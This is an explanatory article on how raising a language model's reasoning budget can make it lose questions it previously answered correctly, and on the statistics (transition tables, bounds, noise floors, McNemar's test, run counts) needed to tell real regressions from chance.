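# Correct-to-incorrect flips as reasoning budgets grow, and why average accuracy can hide them

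## What a reasoning budget is and what it means to lose a question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. On a mathematics problem, it may generate thousands of tokens as it tries a method, checks a step, and switches to another method before answering. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. "Reasoning" is a technical term here and does not imply human-like thought. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses it for any model that outputs such a trace.

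A reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may generate, or does generate, while working on a question before its answer is scored. A larger budget takes more time and money, and usually raises the score. *Argo-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 33.3 at low effort, 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra-high on 210 tasks from a benchmark of company data work. But the mean can rise even when the model fails some questions it answered correctly with less reasoning. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that this happens often. How to interpret such a failure depends on how the experimenter enlarged the budget and how many times the model attempted each question.

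### Three ways to change the budget

Most users change the budget through an effort setting, a named level such as low, medium or high. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the setting is a few words in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question), for example "Reasoning: low". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a higher level increases the average length of the trace. Because this is only an average, high effort may well produce a shorter trace than medium on some questions.

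The names of reasoning settings do not mean the same thing across providers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat a request for medium as high, as *Argo-Bench* notes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. Comparing "medium" with "high" on Kimi K3 would therefore mean comparing a setting with itself, and any questions lost between the two would be lost by chance.

A token cap is a blunter control. It is a hard limit on generated tokens that the model normally isn't told about, and the output stops when it reaches the limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, raising the cap step by step and keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% at 256, where 59.2% of responses still hit the limit, and 93.18% at 1,024, where almost none did. In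 a separate run with the model's reasoning mode switched on and a cap of 256, the average trace used all 256 tokens, leaving no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

Effort settings and caps can operate together. Moonshot AI's *kimi k3 quickstart* lists an effort field with the values low, high and max, and a separate limit on completion tokens that defaults to 131,072. A model at high effort under a tight cap can therefore score badly because it runs out of tokens before it finishes answering.

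The third method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, developed for a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the trace once it reaches a chosen length, and the model then gives its best current answer. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker and append the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2, then rereads the question after the inserted "Wait", counts again and gets 3. On 30 competition problems, the technique raised accuracy from 50% to 57% before the gains flattened out, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), attributes most or all of the scaling to the shortening half of the method. Appending "Wait"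 repeatedly gave erratic results, with the s1 model's score rising at the fourth and falling at the fifth.

Some products mix the methods. Sun and colleagues say that Qwen3 enforces its thinking budgets by interrupting the reasoning while the model runs. This amounts to the shortening half of budget forcing. According to Raschka, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra lets users combine a learned effort mode with an external limit that ends the reasoning trace.

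Token caps, budget forcing and effort settings change reasoning in different ways, so losing a question means something different under each. If a response finishes within the smaller cap and the model generates the same tokens again, the larger cap changes nothing. Raising a cap therefore cannot by itself lose a question, and a loss between two caps must come from the model generating different tokens in the second run. With budget forcing, the longer trace can continue the shorter one after the model has reached an answer, so a loss may mean that the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Traces from two effort settings can differ from the first word, and the model may have used a different method from the start.

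### Training a model to follow an effort setting

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the kind of response that earned a reward more likely. In the simplest version a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. To teach effort levels, developers can put the level into the prompt and charge for length. For Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, Raschka reconstructs the reward roughly as

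R = C − λ(e) × T

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the number of tokens generated, e is the requested effort, and λ(e) is the price per token. The price is steep at low effort and mild at high effort. Thinking Machines Lab has not published the exact formula.

Sun and colleagues report that Moonshot AI penalises Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. In agentic tasks, where the model acts through software tools over many steps, the count includes what the model writes into its tool calls. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trains separate specialist models, each with its own length penalty and context window, and then distils them by training one model to reproduce their behaviour. Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning, pairing each effort label with example responses of the desired length so that the model learns the association. NVIDIA started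 this way with Nemotron's medium mode, using traces that gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort.

These recipes don't guarantee that high effort solves everything medium solves, or that medium solves everything low solves, as Sun and colleagues point out. Training raises the average reward over many problems, and no term in R compares one question at two effort levels. Suppose an update raises the high-effort success rate on question A from 30% to 70% and lowers it on question B from 90% to 80%. The average over the two rises from 60% to 75%, so training favours the update, even if low effort still solves B nine times in ten. Lowering the per-token penalty makes long responses lose less reward, but it doesn't protect the questions that a short response already gets right. Supervised fine-tuning gives no better guarantee, since it mainly teaches the model how long a trace should be.

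### One question at three settings

A hypothetical model answers the question "How many divisors of 3,600 are perfect squares?" once at each of three effort settings. The correct answer is 12. At low effort, the model misses that 16 divides 3,600 and answers 8. At medium effort, it answers 12. At high effort, it reaches 12, then wrongly excludes 1 and answers 11.

A flip occurs when the model answers a question correctly at one budget and incorrectly at another. An observed gain is a flip from incorrect at the lower budget to correct at the higher one, and an observed loss is the reverse. This question is an observed gain from low to medium and an observed loss from medium to high. It does not flip between low and high, so testing only those two budgets would miss the correct answer at medium.

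The word "observed" matters because a model's output varies from run to run. A model's solve probability is the chance that it answers a given question correctly at a given budget over repeated runs. If that probability is 80% at both medium and high, an observed loss is due to chance. If it falls from 80% at medium to 60% at high, the question is a true regression, meaning that more reasoning makes the model worse at it. One run at each setting cannot distinguish these cases. It can also miss a true regression, since in the second case the model would still answer correctly at both settings almost half the time (0.8 × 0.6 = 48%). The literature's terms blur this distinction. Sun and colleagues call observed losses "regressions", although they say explicitly that they have not established a fall in solve probability.

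### Several attempts at each question

Many evaluations therefore run each question k times. Mean accuracy, written mean@k or avg@k, is the share of all attempts that are correct. For instance, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page reports averages over 32 runs on mathematics contests. The other common measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, so it equals mean accuracy when k = 1.

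With more attempts, mean accuracy and pass@k can disagree badly about losses. If p is the solve probability and the attempts are independent, the chance that a question counts as solved is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the true regression above, with four attempts, that chance falls only from 99.8% at medium to 97.4% at high, so pass@4 will almost always show no change even though mean accuracy on the question has dropped by 20 points. A question is lost under pass@4 only if the model fails all four attempts, which is much stronger evidence of a regression when the lower setting solved the question easily. The evidence is weak when the lower setting solved it only once in four tries, because a question with a 10% solve probability passes only about one time in three and can easily be lost by chance. Sun and colleagues used ten attempts on one of their benchmarks and four on another, but only one on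 long agentic tasks, where repeats were too expensive.

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 30 problems a year for strong high-school students, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.
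- MATH-500: 500 competition mathematics problems, graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.
- Terminal-Bench: tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, 89 of them in version 2.1.
- SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering tasks inside existing code repositories, of which Sun and colleagues ran a sample of 44.

The sizes are worth keeping in mind. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

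### Where the terms come from

Before reasoning models existed, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) described the same problem in image classifiers. It defined a negative flip as an image that the old model labelled correctly and the new one mislabels, and a positive flip as the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test images, including those the old model got wrong. Two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images with no gain in accuracy. To reduce negative flips, the researchers added a training term that keeps the new model close to the old one, especially on images the old one had classified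 correctly. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%. The effort-training recipes above have no equivalent term.

The same concern arose for language models in work on compression, which shrinks a model so that it needs less computing power to run. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six schemes for storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Accuracy moved by 2% or less, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between correct and incorrect. That figure counts changes in both directions, so where accuracy stays level, half of them are losses. The balance puzzled the researchers, since a random disturbance should make more correct answers incorrect than the reverse. They suggest that the models' incorrect answers had smaller probability margins and so changed more often. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision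 Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses "flip" more broadly, for any case where compression changes the model's most probable next token, whether or not the answer changes. Felicio traces the study of such disagreement back to 2016 work on "churn" between retrained models.

The term "overthinking" entered the discussion in late 2024, when *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used it to mean wasted reasoning. It often has a different meaning now. Asked for 2 plus 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions over 901 tokens, although it had the answer after 39. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. The paper's efficiency measure gives a response credit if any solution in it is correct, even if the model later switched to a wrong answer.

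*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses "overthinking" for that second kind of failure. The paper applies budget forcing to two open models at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and it adopts the existing term "negative flip" for an answer that goes from correct to incorrect between one length and the next. "Overthinking" can therefore mean either using too many tokens to reach a correct answer or changing a correct answer to an incorrect one, and only the second counts as losing a question.

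## The arithmetic by which an average hides losses

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions twice, once at low effort and once at high effort. It gets 140 right at low and 150 right at high, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Sorting the questions by their two results gives a transition table:

| | Correct at high | Incorrect at high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at low | 128 | 12 (losses) | 140 |
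| Incorrect at low | 22 (gains) | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Benchmark scores come from the totals along the edge of the table, while the losses and gains are inside it. The 140 questions correct at low are the 128 correct both times plus the 12 losses. The 150 correct at high are the same 128 plus the 22 gains. Subtracting one from the other removes the 128 and leaves

change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / number of questions

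which here is (22 − 12) / 200, or 5 percentage points. This accounting identity holds for any two sets of results on the same questions, whether the flips come from better reasoning or from luck. A five-point rise on 200 questions means ten more gains than losses. Ten gains and no losses would produce it, and so would 60 gains and 50 losses. Sun and colleagues express the point with sets: the set of questions solved at high effort can be the larger one without containing the set solved at low effort.

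Nearly identical averages can come from quite different numbers of losses. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B attempt 2,000 mathematics problems and then gave it a second call to improve each attempt. This adds reasoning in a different way from raising an effort setting, but the arithmetic is the same. The first attempts were 78.85% correct. Accuracy rose to 89.75% after a second call with the instruction to check the work and revise it if needed, and to 89.80% after one with the instruction to find the earliest concrete error before recomputing. The two results differ by only one problem, but the model got 47 previously solved problems wrong with the first instruction and 29 with the second.

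### Checking a published table

The identity can also be used to check any published table of flips, because the number correct at the lower budget, plus the gains and minus the losses, must equal the number correct at the higher one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort. At extra-high it solved five new tasks and lost eight, and 76 + 5 − 8 is 73, the count that Sun and colleagues report. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks, they found that Claude Sonnet 5 went from 90 solved at high effort to 85 at extra-high, with 7 gains and 12 losses. These figures also satisfy the identity, as do those from Dip and colleagues above, but the AIME flip table published by Zhou and colleagues does not.

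When a paper reports the losses but not the gains, the gains can be calculated from the identity. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Dip and colleagues found that using a second call to verify every answer lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 72.32%, and that 5.94% of answers went from correct to incorrect. So 1.77% must have gone from incorrect to correct.

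The test is fair only if the accuracies and the flips come from the same runs, cover the same questions and use the same scoring rule. Dropping a few refused or unfinished answers from one side is enough to invalidate it, and rounding can shift the result by a fraction of a question. Passing is only weak evidence that a table is correct, because a counting error that adds ten losses and ten gains leaves the difference unchanged.

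A reported loss of zero also needs checking. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 76.0% with a limit of 8,192, and the entry for answers made wrong by the longer limit is 0.0%. This is probably because the researchers counted a flip only when a second call changed an answer, and the longer attempt involved no second call. Given the two accuracies, the model could have answered as many as 24% of the questions correctly at the shorter limit and incorrectly at the longer one.

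### What two averages leave open

That 24% comes from a simple bound. Let a be the accuracy at the lower budget and b the accuracy at the higher one. A model can lose only questions it had solved, so the share lost is at most a. Every lost question is incorrect at the higher budget, so the share is also at most 1 − b. And if accuracy fell, the losses must at least account for the fall. Together these give

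max(0, a − b) ≤ share of questions lost ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

and without further information, any value in the range is possible. For 70% rising to 75%, the range runs from nothing to 25% of all questions. At the top of it, the model would lose 50 of the 140 questions it solved at low effort, more than a third, and solve all 60 that it had missed. Its score would still be five points higher.

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses them for experiments on people, such as a test of two versions of a website. If half the users click under either version, switching may affect nobody, or it may win over half of the users and put off the other half. Kallus concludes that we cannot call a change harmless from a zero average effect alone. The uncertainty is permanent because nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved under the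 other version. On a benchmark, the evaluator can ask a model the same question at both budgets, and has usually done so already to compute the averages. Readers need the bounds mainly because results for individual questions often go unpublished.

The Terminal-Bench results show how loose the bounds can be. GPT-5.6-sol solved 68 of the 89 tasks at both low and medium effort, so it could have lost anywhere from 0 to 21 tasks based on the scores alone. Its scores of 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high imply between 3 and 16 losses, and the actual number was 8. The range is widest when accuracy is near 50% at both budgets, because the model could then lose one half of the questions and gain the other half without changing the average. The range is narrowest near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that scores 99% at the higher budget cannot have lost more than 1% of the questions.

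### Adding a medium setting

With three budgets there are eight possible patterns. Write C for correct and W for wrong, in the order low, medium, high, and suppose the 200 questions divide as follows:

| Pattern | Questions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | 122 | correct throughout |
| CCW | 6 | lost at high |
| CWC | 6 | lost at medium, recovered at high |
| CWW | 6 | lost at medium and not recovered |
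| WCC | 16 | gained at medium and kept |
| WCW | 4 | gained at medium, lost again at high |
| WWC | 6 | gained at high |
| WWW | 34 | wrong throughout |

Accuracy is 70% at low, 74% at medium and 75% at high, a smooth curve with diminishing returns. The flips behind it are these:

| Comparison | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Medium to high | 12 | 10 | +2 |
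| Low to high | 22 | 12 | +10 |

The net changes between adjacent budgets, 8 and 2, add up to the net change of 10 from low to high, but the losses, 12 and 10, add up to 22, while only 12 questions go from correct at low to incorrect at high. Ten questions account for the difference. Six (CWC) are correct at low, wrong at medium and correct again at high. The other four (WCW), like the earlier question about divisors, are wrong at low, correct at medium and wrong again at high. Each of the ten adds one loss and one gain to the adjacent comparisons and nothing to the comparison of low with high, so the adjacent gains, 32 in all, also exceed the low-to-high gains by ten.

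So the model lost 12 questions from low to high, and 22 questions went from correct to incorrect at one or more steps along the way. The first count matters to someone choosing between the two extremes. The second describes how unstable the results are across the whole range of settings, and testing more budgets can raise it but never lower it. A question that is correct at low and wrong at high must drop somewhere between them, whatever the intermediate results are, and extra budgets can also reveal temporary drops that the two ends do not show.

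Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) use the any-step count in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They ran four models under seven token caps, from 64 to 4,096, and called a question non-monotone if its result went from correct to incorrect at any step. The share of non-monotone questions ranged from 3.6% to 25.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark, and some were non-monotone because responses were cut off. The 3.6% is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, the same 1,319 grade-school problems that Verma used. In the same runs, that model got about 0.1% of the problems right with 64 tokens, so its end-to-end loss from 64 to 4,096 tokens cannot be more than about 0.1%.

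A third method gives a still larger number by counting, for each question, every pair of budgets with a correct result at the lower budget and an incorrect one at the higher. The worked example has 12 + 10 + 12 = 34 such pairs, from 22 questions. Guedes de Souza and Panisson list 550 cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and describe them as unique questions. They are almost certainly pairs, because 550 questions would be 42% of the benchmark, and the maximum they give for any model and benchmark is 25.8%.

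### Losses as a share of what?

The 12 questions lost between low and high are 6% of the 200 questions, 8.6% of the 140 that were correct at low, and 24% of the 50 that are incorrect at high. Published loss rates use all three denominators, sometimes under the same name. Yan and colleagues' negative flip rate is a share of all test images, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the term for the share of previously correct answers that become incorrect when a newer model version replaces an older one. The two rates differ greatly when the older model was weak. In one of the paper's comparisons on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the older model had solved only 43 of the usable tasks. Ten losses would be 23% of those 43 and 6% of the full 164.

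Dividing by all questions gives a rate that fits directly into the identity, so a reader can compare it with the change in accuracy. Dividing by the previously correct questions gives the risk to a user who already has a working answer at low effort and is considering switching to high. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the share of errors, which it calls negative flip impact. This is the proportion of the new model's errors that the old model did not make, 24% in the example.

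Losses as a share of all questions cannot exceed the new error rate, so a model that makes many errors has more room for losses than one that makes few. Yan and colleagues therefore also divided the loss rate by a × (1 − b), the loss rate expected if being right the first time had no bearing on being right the second. In the worked example, the expected rate is 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%, or 35 questions, and the actual 12 losses are about a third of that. Without their extra training term, a retrained image classifier lost 6.44% of the images on one dataset and 7.77% on a second. After the adjustment, the figures were 30.5% and 31.9%, so most of the apparent gap came from the second dataset being harder.

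Zhou and colleagues avoid the choice by dividing losses by gains, a quantity they call the flip ratio. It is above 1 exactly when accuracy has fallen, which the two averages already show. Its size is harder to interpret, because the ratio can rise even when losses fall. In the worked example, losses go down from 12 between low and medium to 10 between medium and high, but the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.83 because gains fall from 20 to 12. At large budgets, most of the solvable questions have already been solved, so few gains remain and the ratio climbs almost regardless of the losses. In the AIME table from Zhou and colleagues, the ratio grows about 34-fold, from 0.22 at the smallest budget shown to 7.55 at the largest. Over the same range, the listed losses rise less than threefold, from 31 to 83, while the gains fall from 142 to 11.

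When both counts are small, one question can change the conclusion. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol gained two tasks and lost three between high and extra-high effort, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5. One more gain would have made it 1.0. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar ratio on the same benchmark, 1.7, but with four times as many losses (12 losses and 7 gains). A table with both counts and the number of questions gives readers more information than the ratio alone, which they can calculate from the counts.

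### Easy and hard questions in one average

A benchmark average can also rise while accuracy falls on a large part of the benchmark. Suppose 130 of the 200 questions are easy and 70 are hard. From low to high effort, the model goes from 126 to 124 correct on the easy questions and from 14 to 26 on the hard ones. The total still rises from 140 to 150, or from 70% to 75%. A company whose customers ask almost only easy questions would be slightly worse off at high effort, but it couldn't tell that from the average.

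Dip and colleagues found something close to this when they had Qwen3-4B verify all its GSM8K answers. Overall accuracy was 93.40% both before and after verification, because gains on a few problems offset losses on the rest. In 38 of the 1,319 cases, the first attempt had hit its token limit, and verification raised accuracy on these from 15.8% to 52.6%. In the other 1,281, the model had finished its first attempt, and verification lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

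Calculating the limits for each group and adding them up also narrows the bounds, as Kallus shows in general. The pooled GSM8K accuracies are compatible with a loss of anything from 0% to 6.6%. The two groups taken separately imply a loss of at least 1.1% and at most 5.7%. The minimum is above zero because accuracy fell among the completed attempts, which can happen only if some correct answers became incorrect. The measured loss was 1.25%, close to the new minimum. A reader who has only accuracies by difficulty level or subject can do the same calculation, and a fall in any group's accuracy proves that some losses occurred.

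The evaluator must define easy and hard questions independently of the results being compared. If the easy questions are those the model solved at low effort, accuracy starts at 100% on them and at 0% on the hard ones, so any change must be a drop on the easy questions or a gain on the hard ones. Almost any pair of runs would then appear to show harm to easy questions.

### Several attempts at each question

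With several attempts per question, the number of losses also depends on the scoring rule. The table below compares pass@4, which needs one correct attempt, with a rule that needs all four to be correct:

| Question | Correct at lower budget | Correct at higher budget | Solved if any attempt is correct | Solved if all attempts are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no change | loss |
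| B | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | loss | no change |
| C | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | no change | gain |
| D | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | gain | no change |

Mean accuracy is 6 out of 16 at both budgets. Each rule gives one loss and one gain, but the questions differ between the rules. The identity still holds for mean accuracy if we replace the count of gains with the sum of all rises in each question's share of correct attempts, and the count of losses with the sum of all falls. Here the rises are 0.75 and 0.25, and the falls add up to the same total.

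Sun and colleagues use pass@k for flips and mean accuracy for overall performance, so the two sets of figures are not meant to match. On GPQA Diamond, the model Inkling solved five questions at least once at low effort but failed all four attempts at them at medium effort. The net gain was 16 of 198 questions, or 8.1 points, so Inkling must have gained 21 questions. Its mean accuracy rose 15.9 points over the same step, from 65.3% to 81.2%, which is equivalent to about 31 questions. Pass@4 does not change when a question goes from one correct attempt in four to four in four. For the same reason, the five losses exclude any question on which Inkling became less reliable but still succeeded at least once.

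## How many losses chance alone produces

A model that answers the same questions twice at the same budget also loses some of them. Language models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to probabilities they have calculated, so a second run takes a different path and may end at a different answer. If a question has solve probability p and the two runs are independent, the model gets it right the first time and wrong the second time with probability

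p × (1 − p)

If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance of a loss between two runs is p × (1 − p), and the chance of a gain is the same. A question the model solves half the time produces a loss in one out of four pairs of runs, and a question it solves 98% of the time produces one in about one out of fifty. Adding up p × (1 − p) over all the questions gives the noise floor, which is the number of losses to expect when nothing has changed.

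Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which a model has a solve probability of 0.98 for 120 questions, 0.60 for 50 and 0.05 for 30. Its expected accuracy is about 74.6%. Between two identical runs it will lose, on average,

120 × 0.0196 + 50 × 0.24 + 30 × 0.0475 ≈ 15.8 questions

or 7.9% of the benchmark, and it will gain as many. The 50 uncertain questions account for 12 of those losses. The count itself also varies between one pair of runs and the next, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an evaluator could see 9 losses or 22 without anything unusual having happened.

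The noise floor depends on how the model's chance of success varies across questions, as well as on its average accuracy. If the model had the same 74.6% chance on every question, the floor would be 19%, or 38 questions. If it always solved 149 questions and never solved the other 51, the floor would be zero. Yan and colleagues divided their loss rates by a × (1 − b), which gives the floor in the first case. This is the highest the floor can be when accuracy is level, and the real floor is usually well below it.

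A model's accuracy is enough for a rough estimate of how many questions it loses by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many models' results question by question and found that a model's probabilities of solving each question tend to follow a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. Most of these probabilities are near 0 or 1, and the rest are spread out between. Under that distribution, the noise floor, meaning the expected share of all questions lost between two runs at the same setting, is a × (1 − a) / 2. That is 12.5% for a model with 50% accuracy, 9.4% at 75% and 4.5% at 90%. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort, so the formula gives five or six losses between two such runs. Sun and colleagues saw it lose eight when it moved to extra-high effort, which is not far above that.

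### Ten regressions in a single pair of runs

Now let the higher budget make a real difference. It raises the 50 uncertain questions from 0.60 to 0.70, and it lowers ten of the 120 easy ones from 0.98 to 0.60. Those ten are true regressions, and large ones. When the solve probability is p at the lower budget and q at the higher one, the chance of a loss is p × (1 − q), and the expected counts are these:

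| Questions | Solve probability, lower → higher | Losses, lower budget run twice | Losses, lower to higher | Gains, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 | | 15.8 | 16.5 | 17.7 |

Expected losses rise by a fifth of a standard deviation, from 15.8 to 16.5, and accuracy rises by 0.6 points. The ten regressions add almost four expected losses, but improvement on the 50 uncertain questions removes three. An evaluator who ran the model once at each budget would see slightly higher accuracy and about as many losses as chance alone would produce.

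The list of lost questions doesn't reliably show which questions got worse either. Fewer than four of the 16.5 losses come from the ten regressions, so about three in four questions on the list did not get worse. Six of the ten regressions are missing from the list because the model happened to solve them at the higher budget too.

The insensitivity comes from how flips add up in general. The expected number of flips between two budgets, counting both losses and gains, is the sum of the noise floors at the two budgets plus the sum of (p − q)² over all questions. Only the last term reflects real change, and squaring shrinks it, so a fall in a question's chance of a correct answer from 0.98 to 0.60 adds only 0.144 flips. In the example, the two noise floors contribute 15.8 and 16.5 of the 34.2 expected flips, and the 60 questions that really changed contribute 1.9.

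### Repeating the runs

To separate true regressions from chance losses, an evaluator can run every question several times at each budget and compare the shares of correct attempts. Suppose the evaluator makes ten runs at each budget and flags a question if the model solved it at least nine times at the lower budget and at most seven times at the higher. In the example, this rule flags just under ten questions on average, about eight of which are true regressions. It takes 4,000 attempts instead of 400.

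Repeated runs also supply a same-budget control, which is an estimate of the noise floor from the model's own behaviour. The evaluator counts losses between pairs of runs at one budget in exactly the way used between budgets. For a question with c correct answers in k runs, the share of ordered pairs of different runs that go from correct to incorrect is

c × (k − c) / (k × (k − 1))

so a question solved three times out of four adds 3/12, or 0.25, to the floor. If the model solves the same question twice in four runs at the higher budget, the between-budget figure is 3/4 × 2/4, or 0.375. One question's figures are very rough, but the sums over a whole benchmark are much steadier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests for unwanted changes in model behaviour, includes a control of this type, a comparison between two samples from the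 same model.

A control can show that losses exceed chance, but finding no excess doesn't rule out regressions. The example has ten large regressions, yet its loss count is practically equal to the number expected from chance alone. Sun and colleagues ran coding agents four times per setting and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. There could have been no regressions, or greater reliability elsewhere could have offset the losses they caused.

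### Choosing on one half, measuring on the other

A single pair of runs exaggerates how much worse the model does on the lost questions at the higher budget. The model scored 100% on them at the lower budget and 0% at the higher only because the evaluator picked them for that result. On fresh runs of the same questions, the model in the example would score 69% at the lower budget and 66% at the higher, so almost the entire fall was due to luck in the first pair of runs. If the two budgets were identical, the entire fall would be due to luck.

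Split-sample selection avoids this error. The evaluator divides the runs at each budget into two halves, uses the first half to choose the suspect questions, and measures their change only on the second. Chance results in the first half don't affect the second, so the second measurement is right on average for the chosen questions. The method can't detect regressions that the first half missed. Adding runs without splitting them reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Under the ten-run rule above, accuracy on the flagged questions falls by about 41 points in the runs used to select them and by about 31 in fresh runs.

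### Whether gains and losses balance

Many studies have only one run per question at each budget. The standard test for such data is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two proportions measured on the same people. It ignores the questions whose result stayed the same. If the two budgets have equal accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a toss of a fair coin, and the test asks how often coin tosses would produce an imbalance as large as the one observed. McNemar's original statistic is

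(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. The transition table in the previous section had 12 losses and 22 gains, so the statistic is 100/34, or 2.9. Its five-point rise in accuracy falls short of significance. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives a probability of 12% for an imbalance at least that large in either direction. For GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains on Terminal-Bench, 13 fair tosses would give eight or more losses 29% of the time.

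Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a one-sided exact version of the paired test to compressed models. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out. In the 200-question table, treating the two accuracies as independent would give their difference a standard error of 4.5 points, while calculating it from the 34 flips gives 2.9. In one of the paper's experiments, compressing parts of Llama-3.1 8B's computation lowered accuracy by 0.79% over several benchmarks, and under the paired test the probability of such a result by chance was about 1 in 59,000. The researchers also criticise Dutta and colleagues for using flips as a sign of damage, arguing that flips often occur in an unaltered model.

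McNemar's test cannot identify the questions that got worse, because it uses only the total numbers of losses and gains. If 50 questions fall from a solve probability of 0.9 to 0.1 and another 50 rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected losses and gains are 41 each. The statistic will usually be near zero, correctly providing no evidence of a change in accuracy. A significant result wouldn't identify individual questions either.

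Dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, works poorly for finding regressions. They recommend it because such questions add cost but no information about average accuracy, and in one case they cut a benchmark almost in half this way. But the regressions that matter most to a user are on questions the model used to solve nearly every time. Someone who looked only at results from the lower budget would think the ten questions that regressed in the example were the safest to drop.

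### How many runs one question needs

To show that a particular question got worse, the evaluator has to compare two proportions on that question alone. Suppose the solve probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of runs at each budget is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 32

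where 0.75 is the average of the two probabilities, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. So a fall of 30 points on one question takes about 64 attempts to establish. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 takes about 200 runs at each budget.

Four runs at each setting, the number Sun and colleagues used on GPQA Diamond, are too few to distinguish a real loss on a single question from chance. The only statistically significant drop would be from four correct answers to none, and a question whose true accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.6 would show that pattern less than 2% of the time.

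Testing many questions requires more runs of each one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 200 tests can produce up to ten false alarms on average when nothing has changed. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 questions, each test must then meet a threshold of 0.025%, so 3.66 replaces 1.96 in the formula and n rises from 32 to 83. The whole benchmark would take 33,200 attempts. An exact test, which suits small counts better, needs a few more runs, roughly 38 for one question and 90 for each of 200.

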